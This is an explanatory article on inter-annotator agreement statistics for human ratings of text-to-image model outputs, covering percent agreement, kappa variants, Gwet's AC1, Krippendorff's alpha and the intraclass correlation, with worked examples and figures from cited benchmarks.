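# Inter-annotator agreement in human evaluation of text-to-image models: which statistics to use and what low agreement means

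## How generated images are rated and what agreement means

Text-to-image models generate images from a written description, called the prompt. To evaluate a model or compare two, researchers ask people to rate the images. Automatic measures are cheaper, but developers check them against human ratings, so a flaw in the human ratings also affects the automatic measures.

Raters often disagree about generated images. One may give an image 5 out of 5 while another gives it 3. Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which different raters give the same image the same or similar ratings. Papers usually report it as a single coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Careless rating, vague questions, ambiguous images and differences in taste can all lower the coefficient.

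### One image and the usual rating tasks

In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected about 108,000 ratings in four formats for images from four models (Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Muse and Imagen). Newer models have since overtaken those four, but the formats are still used. One prompt asked for a cartoon cat in a professor outfit, writing a book titled "what if a cat wrote a book". Suppose a model draws the cat at a desk in a gown and glasses, but one front paw has an extra toe and the book's cover reads "what if a cat cat wrote a bok".

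A Likert scale is a short ordered scale, usually from 1 to 5, on which the rater scores the whole image for one quality. The two most common qualities are fidelity and prompt alignment. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) defines fidelity as how much an image looks like a real photo, and alignment as how well it matches the text. A cartoon cannot look like a photo, so for the cartoon cat, fidelity must mean more broadly how real or free of defects the image looks. The extra toe then counts against fidelity and the garbled title against prompt alignment, although a rater could count the title against both.

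Researchers often attach a description to each point of the rating scale. In *TerraVis*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2026) had raters judge whether images violate real-world constraints, for example through impossible anatomy or objects that float without support. A 5 meant no visible violation, a 4 one minor violation, a 3 several minor ones, a 2 one major violation, and a 1 anything worse. If two raters notice the same defect, such as an extra toe on a cat, but one thinks it minor and the other thinks it major, their ratings are 4 and 2.

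Instead of giving an image a single number, raters can answer a checklist of yes/no questions. Is there a cat? Is it a cartoon? Does it wear a professor's outfit? Is it writing a book? Does the title match the prompt? Some questions depend on others, since the one about the outfit makes no sense without a cat. An attentive rater would answer yes to four of these questions and no to one. Researchers can score the image as 4/5 = 0.8, or they can pass an image only when every answer is yes, in which case this one scores 0. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge in generated images, uses both rules in different parts of the work. It splits a prompt for a torii gate at a Japanese shrine into three required checks: a gate-like structure, the features of a real torii, and surroundings that fit a shrine entrance. Raters can recognize a gate-like structure by sight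 alone, but they need some knowledge of Japanese architecture to judge the features of a torii.

Checklist questions need careful wording when the prompt contains a negation. For "a non-wooden bench", Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) asked raters in *NegT2IBench* whether the bench is wooden, so the right answer for an image that follows the prompt is no.

In marking tasks, raters mark where the fault is. Wiles and colleagues had raters go through the prompt word by word. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to text inside the image. Raters marked each expected word as right or wrong, and also marked any gap between words where extra text appeared. The score is the number of correct words minus the number of marked gaps, divided by the number of expected words, with a minimum of 0.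 The cat's book should have seven words on its cover. Six are right, "book" is wrong, and a second "cat" appears in one gap, so the score is (6 − 1)/7, or about 0.71. For visual defects, raters in the same study painted over whatever looked wrong, and the score was the share of pixels they painted. If a rater paints over a paw that covers 2% of the image, the score is 0.02.

In a side-by-side choice, the rater sees two images made from the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. For example, the cat image might be paired with one that has a flawless title but no gown. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three raters each compared the same 400 pairs, with the order of the pairs and the left-right placement of the images randomized separately for each rater. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as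 0.

Otani and colleagues expected comparisons to be easier for raters and more consistent, though Wiles and colleagues later measured less agreement on side-by-side choices than on word marking or yes/no questions. Otani and colleagues still preferred scales for their own protocol. A comparison gives only a relative result. An image can win because its rival is poor, and the result stops being useful once the rival model is out of date. Eldesokey and colleagues also objected to the cost. If every model is compared with every other, 4 models require 6 pairings per prompt and 9 models require 36.

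### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The thing under judgement: one image with its prompt, or one pair of images from the same prompt | The cat image together with its prompt |
| Rater | A person who judges items; many papers write "annotator" | A crowd worker who gives the cat a 4 for prompt alignment |
| Inter-annotator agreement | How far different raters give the same item the same or similar ratings | Three raters give the cat 4, 4 and 3 |
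| Reliability | How far a measurement would come out the same with other raters of the same kind | Three new raters from the same pool arrive at nearly the same average for the cat |
| Validity | Whether a measurement captures its intended target | A prompt-alignment score that goes up because the cat is cute lacks validity |
| Accuracy | How often a rating matches a right answer that is known independently of the raters | The cover has a spelling error, so a rater who calls the title correct is wrong |

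Raters can agree and all be wrong. Most people read quickly, so a whole panel could miss the doubled "cat" on the cover. Yu and colleagues cautioned that their own agreement figures did not by themselves establish that each label was factually correct. Measuring accuracy also requires a correct answer to compare the labels with. The prompt specifies the title, but there is no correct answer for how charming the drawing is, so researchers can study the agreement and reliability of charm ratings but not their accuracy.

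These papers also use "agreement" to describe how well an automatic judge's verdicts match human labels, which is easy to mistake for agreement among people. In many benchmarks, the judge is a vision-language model, an AI system that takes images and text as input. Yu and colleagues reported inter-annotator agreement among five human raters as a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, and agreement between their automatic judge and the human labels as a Cohen's kappa of 0.82.

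### Single ratings, image averages and model averages

A rating study produces numbers at three levels: one person's rating of one image, that image's average rating across raters, and a model's average score over many images. The invented numbers below show all three levels for two models, three prompts and three raters.

| Prompt | Model A: ratings | Model A: image average | Model B: ratings | Model B: image average |
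|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat professor | 5, 3, 4 | 4.0 | 3, 2, 4 | 3.0 |
| Torii gate | 4, 2, 3 | 3.0 | 3, 1, 2 | 2.0 |
| Non-wooden bench | 5, 5, 2 | 4.0 | 4, 1, 4 | 3.0 |
| **Model average** | | **3.67** | | **2.67** |

The three raters do not fully agree on any of the six images, and their scores for the bench differ by up to three points. Model A still leads by a full point on every prompt. Three prompts are far too few to rank real models, but the arithmetic is the same in a large study.

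An agreement coefficient usually measures how closely individual raters' scores match on the same image, whereas the claim that model A is better than model B is based on each model's average score. Averaging over raters and prompts cancels some of the scatter in individual ratings, so a ranking can be reliable even when the coefficient is low. Averaging does not remove a bias that all raters share, such as a preference for cute cats.

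All three levels appear in *TEXTCANVASBENCH* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for images with a lot of text. Six graduate students rated 900 images from nine models. Each image received three ratings on each of four 1 to 5 scales, for a total of 10,800 single ratings. Krippendorff's alpha for these single ratings ranged from 0.62 to 0.78, depending on the scale and the language of the prompt. The researchers then averaged the twelve ratings of each image, and averaged each model's image scores over 50 prompts per language. One model's score in one language therefore combines 600 single ratings. The alpha of 0.62, for layout and style with English prompts, measures agreement between pairs of students rating the same image and doesn't show how much a model's score would change with six other students.

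Some coefficients describe average ratings. In *An Evolutionary Agentic Approach for Open-ended Image Quality Perception* (2026), six raters scored each image, and the researchers used the mean score as their reference. They therefore reported ICC(2,k), a version of the intraclass correlation for the average of k ratings, which was 0.859 over 180 images. An average of six ratings varies less than a single rating, so 0.859 is higher than the agreement between two individual raters would be.

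Another small choice is how to average the ratings into a model's score. Otani and colleagues first averaged the ratings of each image and then averaged over images. With three ratings for every image, this gives the same score as averaging all the ratings at once. When some images have more ratings than others, averaging by image first keeps the heavily rated ones from counting more.

### What papers have reported

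Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 text-to-image papers, most of them from the large computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Only 20 included any human evaluation; the other 17 used automatic measures alone. None of the 20 reported inter-annotator agreement, so readers could not tell how well the raters agreed. Eighteen gave the number of samples, and four gave the number of ratings per sample. Ten had raters choose the best of two or more images, nine had them rank several, and three used a Likert scale. These counts add up to 22, so some papers must have used more than one method.

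Failing to report the number of ratings per image is as serious as failing to report the agreement coefficient. Measuring agreement requires at least two people to rate the same image, so it is impossible with one rating per image. When each image has several ratings, readers need to know how many there are to judge how stable the image averages are.

Many new benchmark papers report agreement figures, but it is hard to tell from individual examples what share of the field does. In the neighbouring field of long-form text generation, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that 46% of the papers it reviewed reported inter-annotator agreement, or 51% of those with more than one rater. Reporting may therefore be far from universal for images too.

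The papers that do report agreement use different coefficients. Three benchmarks from October and November 2026 illustrate the spread.

| Source | Task | Raters per item | Coefficient | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Pass/fail checks | 5 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.77 | 83% |
| Yu and colleagues | 1 to 5 scales | 3 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.72 | 57% |
| Fu and colleagues | 1 to 5 scale | 3 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.69 and 0.51 (two prompt sets) | not given |
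| Fu and colleagues | Yes/no: any violation? | 3 | Gwet's AC1 0.60 and 0.56 (same prompt sets) | not given |
| Elfatairy and colleagues | Yes/no per object and statement | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.72 | 85% |

All of these coefficients correct for chance, but they estimate chance agreement differently, and some versions give partial credit for near misses on a scale. Comparing rows is therefore risky, even within one paper. Fu and colleagues had the same raters answer the yes/no question and use the 1 to 5 scale for the same images. The scale has the higher coefficient on one prompt set, and the yes/no question has the higher coefficient on the other. Because the formulas differ, neither result shows which task produced more consistent answers.

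Some researchers compare each rater with the consensus of the others instead of with another individual. *GenScale* (2026), a benchmark of relative object size, did this with nine raters and a weighted form of kappa, and reported 0.77 for one rater and 0.68 for another. These values are not directly comparable with agreement between individuals, because the consensus of eight people is more stable than one person's ratings.

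The figure 0.72 appears twice in the table. Elfatairy and colleagues report it as a Fleiss' kappa on yes/no answers, 85% of which were unanimous. Yu and colleagues report it as a Krippendorff's alpha on five-point ratings, where all three raters chose the same number only 57% of the time.

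## Agreement on yes/no and category judgements

Raters answer many yes/no questions about generated images, such as whether an image has a visible defect. They also sort images into unordered categories, such as kinds of defect. The simplest measure of agreement on these judgements is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer.

With three or more raters, percent agreement can mean either the share of items with unanimous answers or the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over items. When three raters split 2 to 1 on an image, one of the three pairs agrees, so the image counts as 1/3 in the pairwise figure and as 0 in the unanimous one. The 85% unanimity that Elfatairy and colleagues reported for three raters therefore equals 90% pairwise agreement (85% + 15%/3). Papers do not always specify which figure they report. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017),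 in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three raters classify 57 medical trials. Their results table gives unanimous agreement for one question (84.2%, or 48 of 57 trials) and pairwise agreement for another (87.1%).

Percent agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Newman and Kohn, in the textbook chapter *Reliability and Measurement Error*, give the example of two radiologists who each call 5 of 200 X-rays abnormal, but never the same one. They still agree on 190 of the 200, or 95%. Image studies have equally lopsided questions. In the study by Fu and colleagues, raters could mark an image, such as a logo or a chart, as outside the scope of the task, and fewer than 1% of the images from one prompt set were out of scope. Two raters who each marked a random 1% of images would still agree on about 98% of all the images.

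### Correcting for chance

Chance-corrected coefficients compare the observed agreement with the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the difference between perfect agreement and the agreement expected by chance, and the coefficient is the fraction of that difference the raters achieved. It is negative when raters agree less often than they would by chance. The main coefficients for categories all have this form and differ in how they estimate chance agreement.

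Cohen's kappa, from 1960, uses each rater's own rate of yes answers. Suppose two raters judge 100 images for a visible defect, with these results (Case A):

| | Rater 2: defect | Rater 2: no defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: defect | 45 | 8 | 53 |
| Rater 1: no defect | 7 | 40 | 47 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

If the two annotators answered independently at these rates, both would say "defect" on 0.53 × 0.52 = 27.6% of images and both would say "no defect" on 0.47 × 0.48 = 22.6%. Chance agreement is the sum, about 0.501. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.501)/(1 − 0.501), or about 0.70.

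Scott's pi (1955) pools both raters' answers into one rate. In Case A the pooled rate of "defect" is 52.5%, so chance agreement is 0.525² + 0.475² = 0.501, and pi is also 0.70.

Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi differ when one rater is stricter than the other. If one rater flags 60 of 100 images and the other flags only 30 of those 60, they agree on 70 images. Cohen's chance term is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46, which gives a kappa of 0.44. Scott's chance term uses the pooled rate of 45%, so it is 0.505 and pi is 0.39. If both raters had flagged 45 images and still agreed on 70, kappa would also be 0.39. Two raters with different standards can therefore get a higher kappa than two raters with the same standard and the same percent agreement.

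Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's method to any fixed number of ratings per item. Observed agreement is the proportion of rater pairs that agree, and chance agreement is calculated from each answer's share of all ratings. Suppose three raters judge ten images. All three say yes on six and no on one, and they split two to one in favour of yes on the other three. Observed agreement is (7 + 3 × 1/3)/10 = 0.80. Of the 30 answers, 24 are yes, so chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and Fleiss' kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Krippendorff's alpha gives nearly the same value on complete yes/no data, and also handles rating scales and missing ratings.

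A reader can also use the formula in reverse to recover the balance of answers when a paper leaves it out. Elfatairy and colleagues reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72, and their unanimity figure implies 90% pairwise agreement. If both numbers describe the same pool of answers, chance agreement must have been about 0.64, so roughly 77% of the answers fell in the same category.

Cohen's kappa suits two fixed raters who both judge every item, because each has a meaningful rate of yes answers. For three fixed raters, researchers can average kappa over the three pairs, and the separate values show whether one rater agrees less with the other two. Crowd workers usually rate only a few items each, so "rater 1" in a crowd dataset may be a different person on every image and has no meaningful yes rate. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) treats crowd workers within one experiment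 as interchangeable for this reason. Fleiss' kappa rests on the same assumption, so it fits crowd data better.

### The kappa paradox

In Case B, the same two raters judge 100 images from a model that draws hands badly. They again agree on 85 images, and the disagreements again split 8 to 7, but now both say "defect" on 84 images and "no defect" on only one. Rater 1 says "defect" on 92 images and rater 2 on 91, so chance agreement is 0.92 × 0.91 + 0.08 × 0.09 = 0.844. Kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.04.

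| Coefficient | Case A: chance term | Case A: value | Case B: chance term | Case B: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.501 | 0.70 | 0.844 | 0.04 |
| Scott's pi | 0.501 | 0.70 | 0.844 | 0.04 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.499 | 0.70 | 0.156 | 0.82 |

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti called this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. They and later critics, including Byrt and colleagues in 1993, objected that kappa depends on the make-up of the sample as well as the raters' consistency.

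Kilem Gwet proposed a replacement for kappa and pi in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). In his example, two raters classified 125 people. Both said "plus" for 118 of them and they disagreed on the other 7. Agreement is 94.4%, yet Scott's pi is −0.03, which he considered the opposite of what intuition suggests. In his view, kappa and pi go wrong because their chance terms treat every rating as a possible guess, when raters probably guess on only some items.

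AC1 is meant to correct only for agreement that comes from guessing. When at least one of two raters chooses between two categories at random, they will agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of items that involve a guess. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it from the balance of answers. Random guesses tend to split evenly, so the estimate rises as the answers become more evenly split. With a pooled yes rate of p, the estimated share is 4p(1 − p) and chance agreement is 2p(1 − p). In Case B, p is 0.915, so the estimated share is 31% of images and chance agreement is 0.156. AC1 is then (0.85 − 0.156)/(1 − 0.156), or about 0.82.

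Gwet tested the coefficients on simulated raters who each guessed on 5% of items, in a population where 95% of items belonged to one category. In samples of 100 items, kappa averaged 35% below the reliability built into the simulation, while AC1 was within 1%. Kappa also varied more between samples, with a standard deviation of about 0.16, compared with 0.03 for AC1.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, were not persuaded by the simulation. They found it unsurprising that AC1 came closest to the "true" reliability, because that reliability comes from the same model of guessing that Gwet used to derive AC1. They also pointed out that 2p(1 − p), AC1's term for chance agreement, is the probability that two independent raters with the same yes rate will disagree. In Case B, AC1's chance agreement of 0.156 is 1 minus Scott's 0.844. For a fixed percent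 agreement, AC1 therefore rises as answers become more lopsided, although lopsided answers make chance agreement more likely.

Their strongest example against AC1 has two raters who each say yes to 90 of 100 items and never say no to the same one. They agree on 80 items, the lowest number possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. AC1 is 0.95 for the two radiologists who never called the same X-ray abnormal. Gwet's own example of 125 people shows the same pattern, with one rater saying "minus" twice and the other five times, never about the same person.

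AC1 also depends on guessers choosing yes and no with equal probability. A bored crowd worker is more likely to click the same answer every time. Two workers who click "no defect" on every item get an AC1 of 1. Kappa is undefined in that case, because chance agreement is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

Still, the low kappa in Case B doesn't prove that the raters are poor. Rater 1 marked 8 images as defect-free and rater 2 marked 9, with one in common. Random picks would overlap on 0.7 images on average, so there is almost no evidence that either rater can recognize a defect-free image. But if all 100 images had a defect and each rater overlooked it 8 or 9 times, the counts would look much the same, and both raters would be right more than 90% of the time. We can't tell from Case B whether the raters are that accurate or just say "defect" out of habit. To find out, we would need more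 images without defects.

How much this matters depends on what the ratings are for. In Case B, the choice of rater barely changes the estimated defect rate, which is 92% from one rater's answers and 91% from the other's. But the ratings are no use for picking out defect-free images, say as training examples, because the two raters would choose almost entirely different ones.

### What happens as models improve

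Skewed answers are common in image evaluation and can become more common as models improve, because fewer images have a given defect. The table below applies Gwet's formulas to two raters who make independent errors and are each right 90% of the time, whether or not an image has a defect. Only the share of images with a defect varies.

| Images with a defect | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 | Flagged images that really have a defect |
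|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 90% |
| 10% | 82% | 0.39 | 0.74 | 50% |
| 5% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 32% |
| 1% | 82% | 0.07 | 0.78 | 8% |

The critics' best point is that kappa can differ greatly between a weak model and a strong one, even when the same people rate both with equal care. The falling kappa is therefore not a sign of careless raters.

The last column also supports kappa's defenders. When 1% of images have a defect, a rater who is right 90% of the time still flags about 10% of the good images. These false alarms far outnumber the correct flags, so only 8% of the flagged images have a defect. The raters are as skilled as before, but a single rater's flag is now unreliable, and percent agreement and AC1 don't reflect that.

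Zec and colleagues recommended AC1 after a comparison on real data, and suggested that it might always be appropriate. When raters judged whether a trial randomized individuals or whole communities, one never chose "community" and the others chose it 4 and 6 times, which gave a kappa of 0.04 and an AC1 of 0.88. When they judged the type of trial design, kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78. But that AC1 hides a real failure of reliability, because the researchers explained that the raters lacked the expertise to tell the less common designs from the common one.

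Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found the same gap. Three doctoral students independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, with one yes/no concept per study. The material is text, but the arithmetic carries over to images. In four of the studies fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Pairwise agreement there was between 85% and 90%, yet Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.37 to 0.43. Four of the 14 concepts show how loosely the two measures are connected:

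| Concept | Pairwise agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal policy | 88.0% | 0.73 |
| Western dysfunction | 88.7% | 0.39 |
| Commercial issues | 90.0% | 0.37 |
| Art of rulership | 75.3% | 0.36 |

The coders disagreed in 12% of pairs on fiscal policy and 11% on Western dysfunction. The disagreement expected by chance, calculated from alpha, was about 45% for fiscal policy but only 19% for Western dysfunction, where positive labels were rare. Observed disagreement was therefore a much larger share of chance disagreement for Western dysfunction than for fiscal policy.

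Nakamura and colleagues attributed their low alphas partly to this imbalance. The lack of coder training, a pilot round or discussion of hard cases may also have contributed. The researchers also warned that changing a single label can shift alpha substantially when positives are rare and there are only 100 texts. Kappa behaves the same way in the defect example. If rater 1 changes one answer in Case B from "defect" to "no defect" to match rater 2, kappa rises from 0.04 to 0.15. The same change in Case A raises it from 0.70 to 0.72.

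### What to report

Reporting percent agreement, the share of each answer, and a chance-corrected coefficient together avoids most of these misreadings. For Case B, a paper could write that the raters gave the same answer on 85% of images, that 91.5% of all answers were "defect", and that Cohen's kappa was 0.04. Readers can then see that the raters rarely disagreed and that the sample had too few "no defect" answers to test them on. With two raters, the four counts of the table take no more space and let readers compute any coefficient. With more raters, the paper should also state whether percent agreement is unanimous or pairwise.

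Cicchetti and Feinstein also suggested measuring agreement on each answer separately. This is twice the number of items on which both raters gave the answer, divided by the number of times the two raters combined gave it. In Case B this is 168/183, or 92%, for "defect" and 2/17, or 12%, for "no defect". In Case A the figures are 86% and 84%. For a study that depends on the rare answer, the 12% is more informative than any of the overall coefficients.

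Papers that report AC1 should name it and also give kappa. When two raters have the same yes rate, AC1 is never lower than kappa, and on skewed data it is often far higher. A benchmark that reports AC1 can therefore look more reliable than one that reports kappa, even if the two have identical answers. A confidence interval also helps, especially for kappa on skewed data, where the value may depend on two or three images.

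Researchers who expect one answer to be rare, such as "defective", can measure agreement on a separate set with about equal numbers of defective and clean images, and use the ordinary sample to estimate how often defects occur. Kappa from the balanced set shows whether raters can tell the two kinds apart. It will usually be higher than kappa on the ordinary sample, so the paper needs to state which set the reported kappa comes from.

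## Agreement on rating scales

On a 1 to 5 scale, raters can disagree by a little or by a lot. On Fu and colleagues' violation scale, raters who choose 4 and 5 disagree about one minor fault. If they choose 1 and 5, one saw nothing wrong and the other saw something worse than a major fault. Percent agreement and the ordinary kappas treat both disagreements the same, so they ignore how far apart the ratings are. Coefficients for rating scales give partial credit when ratings are close, which is how Yu and colleagues' five-point ratings could have a fairly high alpha although the raters often chose different numbers.

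### Weighted kappa

In 1968 Cohen extended his kappa to ordered scales by giving each disagreement a weight that grows with the gap between the ratings. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, describes the two usual schemes. Linear weights equal the gap, so a 1 against a 5 counts four times as much as a 4 against a 5. Quadratic weights equal the square of the gap, so it counts sixteen times as much. The formula compares observed with expected disagreement:

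weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed weight / average weight expected by chance)

Suppose three raters score four images for prompt alignment. The images differ widely in quality, so call them the mixed set.

| Image | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Raters 1 and 2 agree on image B and differ by one point on the other three, so their average squared gap is 0.75. The chance term is the average squared gap over all 16 pairings of rater 1's four ratings with rater 2's four ratings, regardless of image, which is 3. Quadratic weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.75/3 = 0.75. With linear weights the result is 1 − 0.75/1.375, or about 0.45, and ordinary kappa is only 0.08. The choice of weights can affect the result more than the choice of raters, so a paper that reports "weighted kappa" without naming the weights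 omits information readers need to interpret it.

Like Cohen's original kappa, weighted kappa takes two fixed raters at a time, so crowd data call for something else.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea for any number of raters:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two ratings of the same image. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two ratings in the whole dataset. The researcher chooses the distance to suit the scale. For interval data, where the steps are equal, the distance is the squared difference.

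In the mixed set, image A has the ratings 1, 2 and 2. Its three pairs have squared differences of 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.667. Each of the other images also has two equal ratings and one that is a point away, so observed disagreement is 0.667 overall.

The twelve ratings are one 1, four 2s, three 3s, two 4s and two 5s. They form 66 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 216, so expected disagreement is 216/66 = 3.273. (Doubling the sample variance of the twelve ratings gives the same number more quickly.) Alpha is 1 − 0.667/3.273, or about 0.80.

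*K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) gives the distances for other kinds of data. The nominal distance, for unordered categories, is 0 if two ratings match and 1 if they don't. The ordinal distance requires only that the points of the scale have an order. It counts how many ratings in the dataset lie between two points, including half of the ratings at each end, and squares the count. A one-point gap therefore counts for more where there are more ratings. In the mixed set, the step from 2 to 3 covers half of the four 2s and half of the three 3s, or 3.5 ratings, while the step from 4 to 5 covers only 2 ratings.

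For the mixed set, alpha is 0.20 with the nominal distance and 0.80 with either the interval or the ordinal distance. Interval and ordinal alpha differ more when many ratings fall on the same point. One argument for ordinal alpha is that the step from "several minor violations" to "one major violation" need not be as large as the step from none to one. But definitions of the ordinal distance vary. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, an R package for computing alpha, lists one that treats neighbouring ranks as equally far apart, which on a 1 to 5 scale is the same as the interval distance.

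Squaring the differences between scores also affects alpha. Hughes analysed 323 pairs of cartilage measurements and found an alpha of 0.84 with squared differences and 0.61 with absolute differences. He advises against absolute differences because they bias alpha downwards.

Alpha can also be calculated when ratings are missing, which is common in crowd work. It uses every available pair of ratings for each image and weights each image by its number of ratings. If rater 3 had skipped image A, the one remaining pair for that image would have a squared difference of 1. Observed disagreement would be (2 × 1 + 9 × 0.667)/11 = 0.727, and alpha would be 0.78. An image with a single rating has no pairs, so it is excluded. If only rater 1 had scored image A, alpha would be calculated from the other three images and would equal 0.74.

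### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, starts from variance instead of distance. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For image ratings, the variance of interest is the variation in quality between images, and the rest comes from raters:

ICC = variance between images / (variance between images + variance within images)

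Researchers estimate these variances from two mean squares. The within-image mean square measures how far ratings scatter around their own image's average. The between-image mean square measures how far the image averages scatter, multiplied by the number of ratings per image. With k ratings per image, the formula for a single rating is

ICC(1) = (between − within) / (between + (k − 1) × within)

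In the mixed set, the between-image mean square is 5.11 and the within-image mean square is 0.333. The result is (5.11 − 0.333)/(5.11 + 2 × 0.333), or about 0.83.

This is close to the alpha of 0.80 because, as Hughes shows, alpha with squared differences is the intraclass correlation under the simplest model, in which a rating is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the image, and random error. The two formulas estimate the total variance slightly differently, but the difference shrinks as the number of images grows.

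Quadratic weighted kappa is also closely related to the ICC. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) cites a 1973 proof by Fleiss and Cohen that the two are equivalent for one form of the ICC, though the equivalence is again only approximate in small samples. The choice among quadratic weighted kappa, interval alpha and the ICC therefore depends more on who rated which images than on any fundamental difference in what the statistics measure.

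### Raters who are consistently harsh

If one rater scores four images 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the raters disagree on every image's score but rank the images in the same order.

| Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 1.00 |
| ICC for consistency | 1.00 |
| ICC for absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 |
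| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | 0.71 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the images, so it doesn't change if one rater always scores one point lower than another. Pearson's correlation also ignores this constant offset. Papers that report correlations between raters as agreement therefore don't show whether a 4 from one person means the same as a 4 from another.

When the same raters score every image, the ICC can treat harshness separately. The model then splits the variance into three parts: images, raters and residual error. The variance between raters measures how far their average scores differ. The ICC for consistency leaves it out of the denominator, and the ICC for absolute agreement includes it:

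consistency = images / (images + residual)

absolute agreement = images / (images + raters + residual)

In the example, the variance between images is 1.67, the variance between raters is 0.5 and the residual is 0, so absolute agreement is 1.67/2.17 = 0.77. Papers write the coefficients for consistency and absolute agreement as ICC(C,1) and ICC(A,1), or as ICC(3,1) and ICC(2,1) in an older notation. The final 1 means that the coefficient describes a single rating, and a k in its place means that it describes the average of k ratings.

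*Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018) shows the difference between absolute agreement and consistency in real ratings of how ready drivers were to take back control of a car. When the researchers normalized the scores to reduce differences between raters, absolute agreement rose considerably and consistency stayed the same. The raters had largely agreed about which drivers were readier but had used the scale differently.

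Whether raters need consistency or absolute agreement depends on how the scores will be used. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, had students rate photographs of faces for traits such as attractiveness. They point out that consistency is enough for picking the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked faces, but that applying a fixed cut-off or interpreting the mean score requires absolute agreement. The same goes for generated images. If every rater scores every model on the same prompts, a harsh rater lowers all the models' scores equally and the ranking stays the same. But if a benchmark passes only images that average 4 or more, a harsh rater can change which images pass. A harsh crowd worker who happens to receive more of one model's images than another's also skews the comparison between those models.

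Liljequist and colleagues recommend computing all three single-rating ICCs instead of choosing a statistical model beforehand. If the values nearly coincide, the raters do not differ systematically and ICC(1) is enough. If the consistency ICC is clearly higher than the absolute-agreement ICC, the raters do differ systematically, and a paper should report both values. This advice assumes that the same raters score every item. In crowd data, each image has a different group of raters, so nobody can separate a rater's harshness from other error, and ICC(1) counts both as variance within images. Krippendorff's alpha does the same, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists this as its drawback.

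*An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* shows how much the coefficients can differ on the same ratings. In this 2026 study, reviewers scored three systems in 21 sessions. Krippendorff's alpha with ordinal distances was 0.44, the mean Spearman correlation between pairs of reviewers was 0.65, and ICC(3,k) was 0.89. ICC(3,k) ignores differences in how harshly reviewers score, and it describes the reliability of averaged ratings rather than single ones. The Spearman figure is also unreliable because a typical pair of reviewers had only four items in common. None of the three numbers is wrong, but a reader who saw only the 0.89 would overestimate how closely individual reviewers agreed.

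### When all the images are good

Now suppose the same three raters score four images from a much better model. Call these the strong set.

| Image | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| F | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| G | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| H | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Each image still has two equal ratings and one that is a point away, so observed disagreement is still 0.667. But eleven of the twelve ratings are now 4s and 5s, so two ratings picked from the whole set are also close together. Expected disagreement falls from 3.273 to 0.773, and alpha falls from 0.80 to 1 − 0.667/0.773, or about 0.14.

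| | Mixed set | Strong set | Both sets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed disagreement | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Expected disagreement | 3.273 | 0.773 | 2.750 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Standard deviation within images | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

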